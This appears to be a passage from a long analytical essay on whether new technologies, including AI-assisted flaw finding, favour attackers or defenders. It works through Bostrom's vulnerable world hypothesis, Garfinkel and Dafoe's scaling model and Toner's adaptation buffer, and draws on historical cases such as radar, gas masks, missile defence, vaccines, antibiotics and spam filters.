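Whether a weapon meets this standard depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions, a single group's success would be enough to meet the standard. Bostrom also describes dangers that don't come from small groups, such as a weapon that gives a powerful state a strong reason to strike first.

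He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he thinks the only general solution is much stronger global governance and policing that could stop almost anyone before they do serious harm. In one version, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, which he estimates could cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. This kind of defense is very different from giving everybody the dangerous technology and expecting the good side to win.

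The economist Robin Hanson objected to an early version of the paper in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had seen no data showing that guns, germs, computers or other technologies let small groups do more and more damage, although people often say they do. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons had become far deadlier over history, but that the heavier ones needed large support teams.

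This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker against "easy nukes", because a sudden discovery would not show up in earlier data, just as nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives drawn in 1930.

Hanson also criticizes Bostrom for looking harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", since it is hard to weigh one extreme and unlikely disaster against another. Worldwide surveillance might prevent a terrorist from destroying a city, but it might also give a tyrant permanent control. Bostrom acknowledges serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them, so his paper cannot establish whether stronger government would be more dangerous than the risks it is meant to reduce.

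Nielsen thinks there could be a very easy way to destroy the world that no one and nothing has stumbled on yet. Science could find it, because people who understand a subject can search directly for the dangerous possibilities, whereas chance covers only a tiny part of what is physically possible. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire and would find the idea implausible until they understood the chemistry, at which point any of them could start one that spread across the planet.

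Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the idea that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if policing and global governance stay weak. This is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, and Nielsen sees many positions between the two. He adds that which view is right does not depend on physics alone. Whether a new germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on the immunity people already have. Some protections could therefore make the world less vulnerable before anyone discovers the threat.

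### Which disadvantages last

Bostrom distinguishes between vulnerabilities that end when protection becomes affordable and those that never end because no protection is possible. Only the second kind gives attackers a permanent advantage by itself, and nobody has shown that future technology will create a vulnerability of that kind that small groups can exploit.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is also permanent, but defenders can offset its effect as long as they reduce each attempt's chance of success as fast as attackers add attempts. Misplaced costs could last just as long, although a change in the law could correct them without any new technology.

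The difficulty of using AI on live systems seems mostly to delay defenses rather than prevent them. Better testing and reversible actions should shorten that delay, even if companies still want a person who can answer for mistakes. Slow installation also only delays protection, but new flaws can appear before earlier ones are fixed. If a hospital takes 471 days to install each fix and attackers learn to exploit a new flaw every 60 days, it will have about eight open flaws at any time, so it is never fully protected even though it eventually fixes each one.

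## The case that the balance depends on investment and timing

If that hospital hired enough technicians to install each fix within 60 days, it would have about one open flaw at a time instead of eight. Some researchers generalize from cases like this. They doubt that attack or defense has a natural advantage, and they expect the same technology to favor either side, depending on how much each spends and how soon.

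### When both sides spend more

The symmetry argument rests on the assumption that equal improvements on both sides cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their investment in the same proportion. In the two cases they worked out in detail, a land invasion and a search for software flaws, growing investment on both sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

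In the land case, suppose an army can cross a border at ten places, each with room for 1,000 soldiers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defender has 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole army to one crossing, loses 200 soldiers, and gets 800 through. If each side has 3,000, the attacker fills three crossings, loses 600 soldiers at each, and gets a total of 1,200 through. But if each side has 5,000, the defender has 500 at each crossing, which is enough to stop all 1,000 attackers who can fit there.

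While a defense is thin, an attacker does well by concentrating on the gaps. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along part of its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940. Historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

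Software flaws follow the same pattern. When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so the defender doesn't know about most of the ones the attacker finds. When both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

As an illustration, take a program with ten flaws. Each side finds each flaw with probability q, independently of the other side, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

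1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰

The last column of the table shows what happens if each flaw the defender finds has only an even chance of repair.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Attacker has a usable flaw, all finds repaired | Attacker has a usable flaw, half of finds repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 9% | over 99% |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, better tools for both sides make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws (q = 0.5), and safer after that. If the defender repairs only half of what it finds, the program never becomes safer, because every increase in q gives the attacker more usable flaws. Even with 90 percent repaired, the attacker still has a 68 percent chance of finding a usable flaw at q = 0.99. The later gain in safety therefore depends on whether maintainers can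 repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, which would have to be measured.

### What the model leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's own version makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides find flaws independently, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. They relaxed these assumptions and found that reasonable changes did not remove the basic pattern.

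The first assumption is probably too pessimistic when AI does the searching. Two copies of the same model are more likely to find the same flaws than two people searching by hand, who may look in different places. If the defender's tool has already found every flaw that the attacker's tool finds, and the defender has repaired them first, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that more overlap favors the defender and could offset the early advantage to attackers, so they call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defense to win only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

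The illustration also treats all flaws as equally dangerous and both sides as equally skilled. It has one attacker and one defender, although a popular program has many of each, and it counts a repair as complete even if thousands of users haven't installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that a company running on Google's infrastructure benefits somewhat from Google's security spending, but often has enough software of its own that it must also pay for its own defense.

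Some conflicts never reach a stage that favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target and the ship fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get past. On average, two or three missiles reach the ship when an attacker launches 10 against 20 interceptors, and 25 do when it launches 100 against 200. To leave no gap, the defender would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would start to hit one another long before that point. Drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defensive swarm might close the gaps, but they are far from certain.

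An AI model that finds flaws ten times as fast has much the same effect as hiring ten times as many people on both sides, so whether it helps attackers depends partly on how thorough the search was beforehand. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers have usually not found the flaws that defenders find, which would put most software near the top of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best study of the subject up to 2019 supported his argument, though not conclusively. Mozilla claims that its browser's defects are finite, which implies that AI can now take Firefox all the way to the bottom row. Other programs, such as an old hospital records system, may still be near the top, so the same model could make them less safe while making Firefox safer.

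### The exposed period

The scaling model compares two levels of effort and says nothing about dates. The exposed period adds them:

exposed period = date the defense is in place − date attackers gain the capability

If the result is zero or negative, the defense was ready in time.

Suppose that attackers learn to exploit a flaw on March 1. Its maintainers start work the same day and release a patch on March 15, and a clinic installs the patch on May 10, so the clinic is exposed for 70 days. Now suppose that AI lets the maintainers write the patch in one day instead of 14, but also lets attackers learn to exploit the flaw 20 days earlier. If the maintainers still start on March 1 and the clinic still takes eight weeks to install the patch, the clinic is exposed for 77 days, a week longer than before despite the faster patch.

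If the clinic cut its installation time to one week, the exposed period would fall to 28 days. That would save more time than writing the patch faster, which could save at most one more day.

Defenders stay exposed for different lengths of time. A phone that updates itself overnight may be safe by the next day, while a factory that can't stop its machines stays exposed until its next scheduled shutdown. The harm also depends on the kind of threat. A year of exposure to a minor fraud may do less harm than a week of exposure to a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

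### When publishing research helps defenders

Publishing a discovery can move both dates in the formula, because attackers and defenders read the same papers. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for deciding whether to publish starts with what each side would have known anyway. Publication brings the attackers' date forward only a little if they would soon have made the discovery themselves or bought it from one another, and it may not bring the defenders' date forward at all if they already knew about the danger.

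Warnings help defenders more in some fields than in others. A large program may contain hundreds of hidden flaws, so its maintainers learn something valuable when a researcher reveals one. But if a technology has a single obvious misuse, such as imitating someone's voice, defenders gain little from hearing about it again.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument, because if all laboratories reasoned this way, they would all publish. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

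Shevlane and Dafoe developed the framework after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it and released their version to show that a malicious group could easily have done the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that less capable attackers matter too. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who can rebuild a model from a paper, but many less skilled groups can't.

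The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own. They are the most likely to make the discovery independently, so they may learn less from publication than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They had no data on actual misuse, so their conclusion is a judgment about which conditions usually hold.

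Their framework also allows for intermediate options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory can describe a result without releasing the code, release the code without the trained model, or build a defensive tool first and publish that. Each option helps different people, because an expert can work from a description but a novice needs something ready to run.

### Where spending would help in cyber conflict

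Lohn looks for the points in a cyberattack where more money or better AI would change the result. He considers several levels of AI ability, from assistants that make frequent mistakes to systems better than any human expert, and several degrees of access, from a few closed models to capable models that anyone can run.

Like Guo and colleagues, Lohn thinks installing patches is the slow step, so he expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. Hardware flaws are harder to fix, because a software patch may not exist or may slow the machine so much that its owner prefers to leave the flaw unpatched.

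Defenders can also slow an attacker down. A network's owner can lock an account after several wrong passwords, or require a person's approval before any program encrypts a hard drive or sends out a very large file. Faster AI doesn't shorten these delays. They reduce productivity somewhat, but the owner can choose to accept that.

Owners have an advantage in computing power too. A company can examine a gigabyte of its own software with the largest model it can afford. An intruder in the company's network has to run a small model on the company's machines or send the data elsewhere, and either may expose the intrusion. This limit doesn't apply when attackers search for flaws in open-source software, which they can do on their own computers.

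Other effects of AI would help attackers even if defenders improved more than attackers did. A cyberattack that takes months to prepare is of little use in a ground invasion that lasts a few days. If AI cut the preparation to a week, commanders could use attacks they would previously have ruled out. Organizations that replace staff with AI may also lose the ability to cope when something goes wrong. Lohn's example is a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can drive by hand after an attack.

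A defender can always disconnect a system or choose not to offer a service. Many countries don't allow internet voting, for instance, because it would be hard to protect. But giving up a service is also a loss. If attacking became much easier, Lohn expects that defenders might have to shut down existing services before anyone had attacked them. People would then be worse off even though the number of successful attacks hadn't risen.

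According to CSET's summary of the study, defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI does their work reliably, they keep up with faster discovery of flaws, and they use their power to impose delays. Lohn describes his results as preliminary and uncertain. They are a good guide to where defenders should invest, but they don't show how much investment would be enough.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

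Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed a way to plan for the exposed period before it starts. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes the cost of building the best model, which keeps rising, from the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

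For this reason she thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists indefinitely would fail. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

There is still a delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when almost anyone can have one. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and has time to prepare. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it becomes widely available. When Toner wrote, open equivalents of the leading closed models appeared months or years after them.

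The exposed period is the time a defense takes to put in place minus the length of the buffer. If the defense takes 18 months and the buffer lasts 12, people are exposed for six months. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and that researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting which capabilities are coming. In this example, three extra months from each would eliminate the exposed period.

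Many of her suggestions for using the time don't involve AI. They include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping the operators of power grids and water systems change their security practices. She presents her suggestions as a sketch because she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

The plan's weakness is that nobody controls how long the buffer lasts. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer. Several dangerous capabilities might also arrive within a few years of one another. If AI advances that fast, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She still prefers to use the time available well, because the alternative is a system of control that becomes more intrusive as it becomes less effective.

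Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider restricting access brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas many separate defenses don't all fail together. They add that governments that neglect those defenses now may have to impose harsher restrictions later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats restriction and preparation as complements. This fits the subtraction above, since restriction lengthens the buffer and preparation makes the defense arrive sooner.

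*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives two reasons why defenders may not always be safe, even with a newer model than the attackers have. A field may approach a ceiling beyond which better models add little, so the defenders' lead disappears. The task may also favor attack. For example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

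### Building the defenses first

A more ambitious approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom described this idea, differential technological development, in his book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a proposal that research funders and regulators delay or stop technologies that increase a risk, and speed up three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a danger that already exists. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as when a DNA synthesizer is built not to make dangerous sequences. Substitute technologies replace a risky one, as solar panels replace coal.

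Governments already do something like this for the climate when they support low-emission energy. The idea is much older, though. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

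The approach works only if someone can predict which technologies will increase a risk and then change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and their 2024 revision, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps that judgment. Both are difficult for general-purpose AI, because skill at attack and skill at repair can arrive together, as they did in Mythos Preview. A developer can still control who gets the model first and what those people build with it before everyone else has it.

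Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a version of the idea called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). He is enthusiastic about technology in general but wants people to concentrate on the kinds that improve defense more than the ability to do harm. The emphasis on decentralization sets his proposal apart from Bostrom's, in which a central authority protects people by watching them.

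The idea has attracted some money. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's original essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies that build defensive technology. But startups need customers, and many of the most useful defenses are public goods of the kind Nielsen describes. For example, a system that detects new diseases in a city's sewage will probably be built in time only if governments or donors pay for it.

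### When a defensive tool helps attackers

One objection is that a program to build defenses may also help attackers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that work on AI defenses can also speed up attacks, and tools that find software flaws are the clearest example.

In the ten-flaw program, the same tool can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on who can use it. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of finding each flaw from 0.1 to 0.5. If only the defender has it, and repairs everything it finds, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw falls from 61 percent to 40 percent. If both sides have it, that chance rises to 94 percent. Access matters much less for a tool that then raises the chance of finding each flaw from 0.5 to 0.99. The attacker's chance falls from 94 percent to 5 percent if only the defender has that tool,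 and to 9 percent if both do. Restricting access is therefore most valuable when a tool finds many flaws but still misses a substantial share, or when repairs lag behind.

Detectors can help attackers less directly. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to build a detector. When the team kept only the Grover articles that passed the detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the detector had first trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

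But the objection doesn't apply to every defense. Lohn warns that people easily overstate how similar attack and defense are. An attacker can't break into a network by asking its users for a second proof of identity, restricting who can open a file, or rewriting old code in a language that prevents common memory errors. In biology, a stockpile of masks doesn't help an attacker make a pathogen.

These safer defenses take longer to put in place. A flaw-finding model can be copied in minutes, which is why attackers want it, but someone has to rewrite each old program, change the settings at each company, and buy and store the masks. A funder who avoids tools that attackers could use will therefore tend to choose slower work, and needs to start earlier to finish before the buffer ends.

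## What the history of earlier weapons and threats shows

If people have usually found defenses against new weapons in time, that is a reason to expect them to do so again. Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar argument in a 2023 post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. He sees little sign that attackers gained a lasting advantage over six centuries of enormous technological improvement, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different.

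### War deaths since 1400

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate rises and falls sharply but has almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He adds that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks still threaten only a small part of the internet economy. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and he sees no rise in biological attacks or in the damage they do.

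His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is also a defender. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. So a tool that makes attacking easier also causes trouble for the people who use it.

This is good evidence that a big advance in technology doesn't have to bring a big rise in violence, but much weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defense. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, points out that deaths in war don't measure that balance. In theory, wars should be more common when attacking is easy, but they may last longer when defending is easy, and a long war can kill more people, as World War I did. Individual weapons did shift the balance. Cannons made castle walls much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire later favored defenders until tanks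 helped attackers again.

Governments also choose whether to fight. If two countries each built a weapon that could kill ten million people in the other, and both were too frightened to use it, the graph would show no deaths even though neither country had any defense.

A stable average also doesn't protect individual societies. Attackers who hold an advantage for ten years can destroy a society before the balance swings back, and O'Keefe notes that history is full of such conquests. He also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600, but largely conceded the point after a reader replied that a slight rise in rare, extreme events isn't enough to establish a trend. Global figures can also hide a catastrophe in one country. Another reader observed that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world's death rate.

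The graph is least informative about attacks by individuals. Someone with a rapid-fire rifle can kill more people in a minute than someone with a musket could, but such crimes barely show up in the graph because they kill so few people compared with a war. Tabarrok's explanation doesn't cover these attackers either, because a person who expects to die has nothing to defend. O'Keefe makes the same point about a hostile AI, which could poison the air without needing to breathe it. The sequencing record is also a weak test, because reading a genome is only one of many steps in making a weapon, and the others may have stayed hard.

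### Bombers, flying bombs and rockets

Single cases can show when a defense arrived and whom it protected, which an average over six centuries can't. On November 10, 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. The only defense he saw was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's.

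The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls Baldwin's speech one of the most misunderstood famous speeches. Baldwin was right about the defenses of 1932, which had no good way to find an approaching aircraft. In February 1935, British scientists detected an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, and by that summer they could do so at 60 miles. When a member of parliament asked in March 1936 whether anything had disproved his claim, Baldwin acknowledged only "valuable progress," according to Hansard's *Air Defence*. By the outbreak of war in 1939, Britain had a chain of radar stations linked by telephone to control rooms that directed the fighters. About 90 percent of fighter flights found the enemy in the Battle of Britain in 1940, whereas before radar commanders were pleased with 30 to 50 percent.

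The defense was ready before the main attack by day, but not at night. London became the Luftwaffe's main target on September 7, 1940. Douglas (1948), in *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, reported that over the next two months the defenders claimed to have destroyed 79 night bombers, about half of one percent of German flights. Engineers had been working on and off since 1936 on radar small enough for a fighter, and the air force had put its limited resources into day fighters.

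Fighters with their own radar began to get steady results in March 1941. On May 10, the night of the heaviest raid on London, the defenders claimed 28 aircraft, or about 5 percent of the attacking force, according to The London Gazette (1948). Fighters without radar, helped by moonlight, claimed 19 of them. Hansard (1941) records that the government counted 144 aircraft destroyed at night during the whole month. The heavy raids then stopped, but mainly because Germany had moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. By then the raids had killed more than 40,000 civilians.

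Even on that night, about 95 percent of the bombers got through. Losses of 5 percent can still defeat a bombing campaign, because the same crews have to fly repeatedly. A crew that flies 20 raids has a 90 percent chance of surviving them all if the risk of being shot down is 0.5 percent per raid, but a 36 percent chance if the risk is 5 percent. Fighter Command's leaders believed they would soon have been shooting down too many bombers for the night raids to continue, but the Luftwaffe left before anyone could find out.

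In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jets, at Britain. Britain had planned its defenses long in advance, but according to *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, the defenders engaged none of the first four bombs, which crossed the Channel on June 13. Early in the campaign, more than half of the bombs that crossed the coast reached Greater London, according to The London Gazette. The defenders moved their guns to the coast, got new equipment, and taught pilots and gunners to stay out of each other's way. On August 28, eleven weeks after the first attack, 97 bombs approached Britain. The defenders brought down 90, and four reached London.

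Those figures come from the commander's report in The London Gazette (1948), which also describes an attack where there were no guns. On Christmas Eve, German aircraft launched V-1s toward Manchester from off the east coast. All thirty that came within range of British tracking stations crossed the coast, and they killed 37 people.

The V-2 rocket, which Germany first fired at London that September, was harder still to counter. Twelve years after Baldwin's speech, the defenders had an answer to the aircraft he feared, but their guns and fighters could not stop a V-2 in flight. Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defenses, wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that his forces could do little except track the rockets and attack the launch areas, and that this did not seriously slow the firing. The rocket's poor accuracy and the small number of launches did more to limit the damage. Hill thought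 bombers could have contained a larger campaign, because Germany would have had to store rockets and fuel in bulk. But he explained that Britain could use bombers this way only because the Allies already controlled the air.

### Gas, and the people without masks

Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres on April 22, 1915. Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cloth. By summer British troops had chemically treated hoods, and from 1916 they had respirators that drew air through a box of charcoal and other filters. A soldier who put one on in time could survive most of the gases then in use. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask no longer gave full protection. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers during the war.

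Gas masks work better for soldiers than for civilians. An army can order everyone to carry a mask, practice with it and post sentries to give the alarm. A family has to have masks that fit, keep them close and hear the warning in time. Britain had handed out about 38 million masks by September 1939, but few countries have made such an effort. In March 1988, more than seventy years after armies first had gas masks, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents and killed thousands of people, most of them civilians without masks.

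British cities never needed their gas masks. Baldwin had expected treaties to fail, saying that "the stern test of war will break down all conventions," and he noted that countries that had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas were teaching their people to prepare for it. But in World War II, although Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas, neither used it on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate on the same scale. So fear of retaliation protected largely the same countries that could afford masks.

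### Nuclear missiles

Fear of retaliation has been almost the only protection against nuclear missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense since 1957 without producing a system that anyone has shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

Much of the difficulty comes from physics. A warhead from North Korea would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow light objects down, a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defenders must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. They could try to hit the missile earlier, while its engines are burning, but most missiles' engines burn for only three to five minutes, and those of North Korea's newest burn for even less. The United States would need about 1,600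 interceptors in orbit to be sure of having one within reach of each of four missiles fired in quick succession.

The system now in place has 44 ground-based interceptors. In 20 tests since 1999, they hit the target 11 times, under scripted conditions that favored the defense. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success and failures were independent, four would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. The defenders would then have about a 66 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads in a ten-warhead attack, and would use 40 of their 44 interceptors. If each warhead traveled with one convincing decoy, they would run out of interceptors. These estimates are optimistic because a design flaw or a good decoy could make all four shots fail together.

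A conventional bombing campaign fails if it loses too many aircraft over repeated raids, but a nuclear attack can do its damage in one. If defenders stopped 95 of 100 warheads, the remaining five could still destroy five cities.

The American Physical Society examined attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles and found that reliably defending against even those is a "daunting challenge." It did not assess a large attack by Russia or China. Both have more missiles and better means of getting past a defense, so the finding is strong indirect evidence that such an attack would be harder to stop. Until 2025, official US policy was to rely on deterrence against both countries.

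From 1972 to 2002 a treaty also limited the missile defenses that Washington and Moscow could build. It was meant to stop each side from building more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. Each country deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, and according to the American Physical Society, worry about missile defenses was an important reason. A partial defense can therefore increase the danger before it protects anyone, a possibility that the symmetry argument leaves out.

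Some supporters of missile defense read this history differently. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, writes that US governments chose not to build defenses against Russia and China even after the treaty ended. He is right that they never made a full attempt, so the record can't prove that a large defense is impossible. But they did spend decades trying to stop a small attack, with little success. In May 2025, President Trump announced a much more ambitious system, Golden Dome, at a price of $175 billion (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*). It is meant to stop missiles from major powers as well as smaller ones (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). A 2026 physics conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome"*, still described the existing system as unproven against a realistic threat.

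A commenter on O'Keefe's post wrote that the defense against weapons that could ruin the planet has so far "consisted of convincing people not to use it." No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so persuasion arguably counts as a defense. But deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker, the attacker has something to lose, and there are few enough potential attackers to watch. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions fairly well, since only governments have managed to build them. Deterrence offers much less protection against a capability that anonymous individuals could use, which is why Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" are so much more dangerous than real ones.

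### Vaccines and antibiotics

Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years before the English doctor Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, 181 years later. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, even though a vaccine already existed.

The smallpox vaccine worked, but for most of its history it did not reach everyone. Early supplies spoiled in the heat, and poor countries lacked the staff to deliver them. In the 1950s manufacturers learned to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it would survive a journey through the tropics, and in 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign. Its teams increasingly looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one instead of trying to vaccinate everybody. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate than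 many other diseases because it infected only humans, nearly every case produced a visible rash, and the virus never changed enough to escape the vaccine.

Vaccine development has become much faster, and the first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. But the smallpox case shows that the third of the four questions can stay open long after scientists have settled the first.

Bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition, so every use of the defense weakens it a little. Doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14 percent of *Staphylococcus* infections were resistant to it in 1946, and 59 percent in 1948. Doctors got a replacement, methicillin, around 1960, and British scientists reported bacteria resistant to it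 in 1961.

Antibiotics remain a defense only as long as someone keeps inventing new ones, and few companies want to. Doctors sensibly save a new antibiotic for patients whom older ones can't help, so it sells poorly. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019, according to an estimate in *The Lancet*. Antibiotics still save far more lives than resistance takes, but by 1948 they were working less well than a doctor would have expected from their results in 1945.

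### Spam and memory errors

Spam filters come closest to what supporters of the symmetry argument expect. By 2003 junk made up about half of all email, and some people feared it would make email useless. Filters that learn from examples made the problem manageable. If the word "refinance" appears in 200 of 10,000 junk messages but only one of 10,000 wanted messages, it is strong evidence of junk, and a filter can combine such evidence from every word in a message. Large email companies run these filters for all their customers, who get the protection without doing anything.

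Spammers were also easy to hurt because they needed to send so many messages to make a sale. In 2008 researchers who had infiltrated a network of hijacked computers counted 28 sales from almost 350 million advertising emails. With so few sales, a filter that stops nine-tenths of the messages that would otherwise get through can ruin the business. Filters work less well against a criminal who writes one careful message to a company's accountant. In 2023 the FBI received reports of about $2.9 billion in losses from this kind of fraud.

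A defense against memory errors existed before the first famous attack that exploited one. On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet, using a buffer overflow as one of its methods. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, which can let an attacker take control. Some programming languages already prevented this by automatically checking that each access stayed within the space set aside. But programmers had written most operating systems in C, which does not check, and they kept using it because it was fast and so much code already depended on it.

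Software makers added partial defenses, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory so that attackers could not easily find their targets. In 2019, more than thirty years after the Morris worm of 1988, Microsoft reported that memory errors still caused about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixed each year. After Google's Android programmers switched to safer languages for most new code, the share of Android security flaws due to memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Old programs that nobody rewrites remain exposed to attacks that exploit memory errors.

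### Four questions for each case

| Threat and defense | Does it exist? | In time? | Does it reach the people exposed? | Does it reduce the harm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day bombers: radar and fighters | Yes | Yes, a year early | Most of Britain | Yes |
| Night bombers: fighters with radar | Yes | About six months late | Mainly large cities | Unclear, because the raids ended for another reason |
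| V-1: guns, fighters and balloons | Yes | Eleven weeks late | London, but not Manchester | Yes, in London |
| V-2: attacks on launch areas | Barely | No | No | No |
| Gas: masks | Yes | Days for wet cloth, a year for good masks | Soldiers far more than civilians | Less so after mustard gas |
| Large missile attack: interceptors | Not so far | No | No | No; deterrence takes their place |
| Smallpox: vaccination | Yes | Thousands of years late | Only after 181 years | Yes, completely |
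| Bacteria: antibiotics | Yes, with constant replacement | Often behind resistance | Many poor patients lack them | Largely, but decreasingly |
| Spam: filters | Yes | A few years late | Nearly everyone | Yes for bulk mail, no for targeted fraud |
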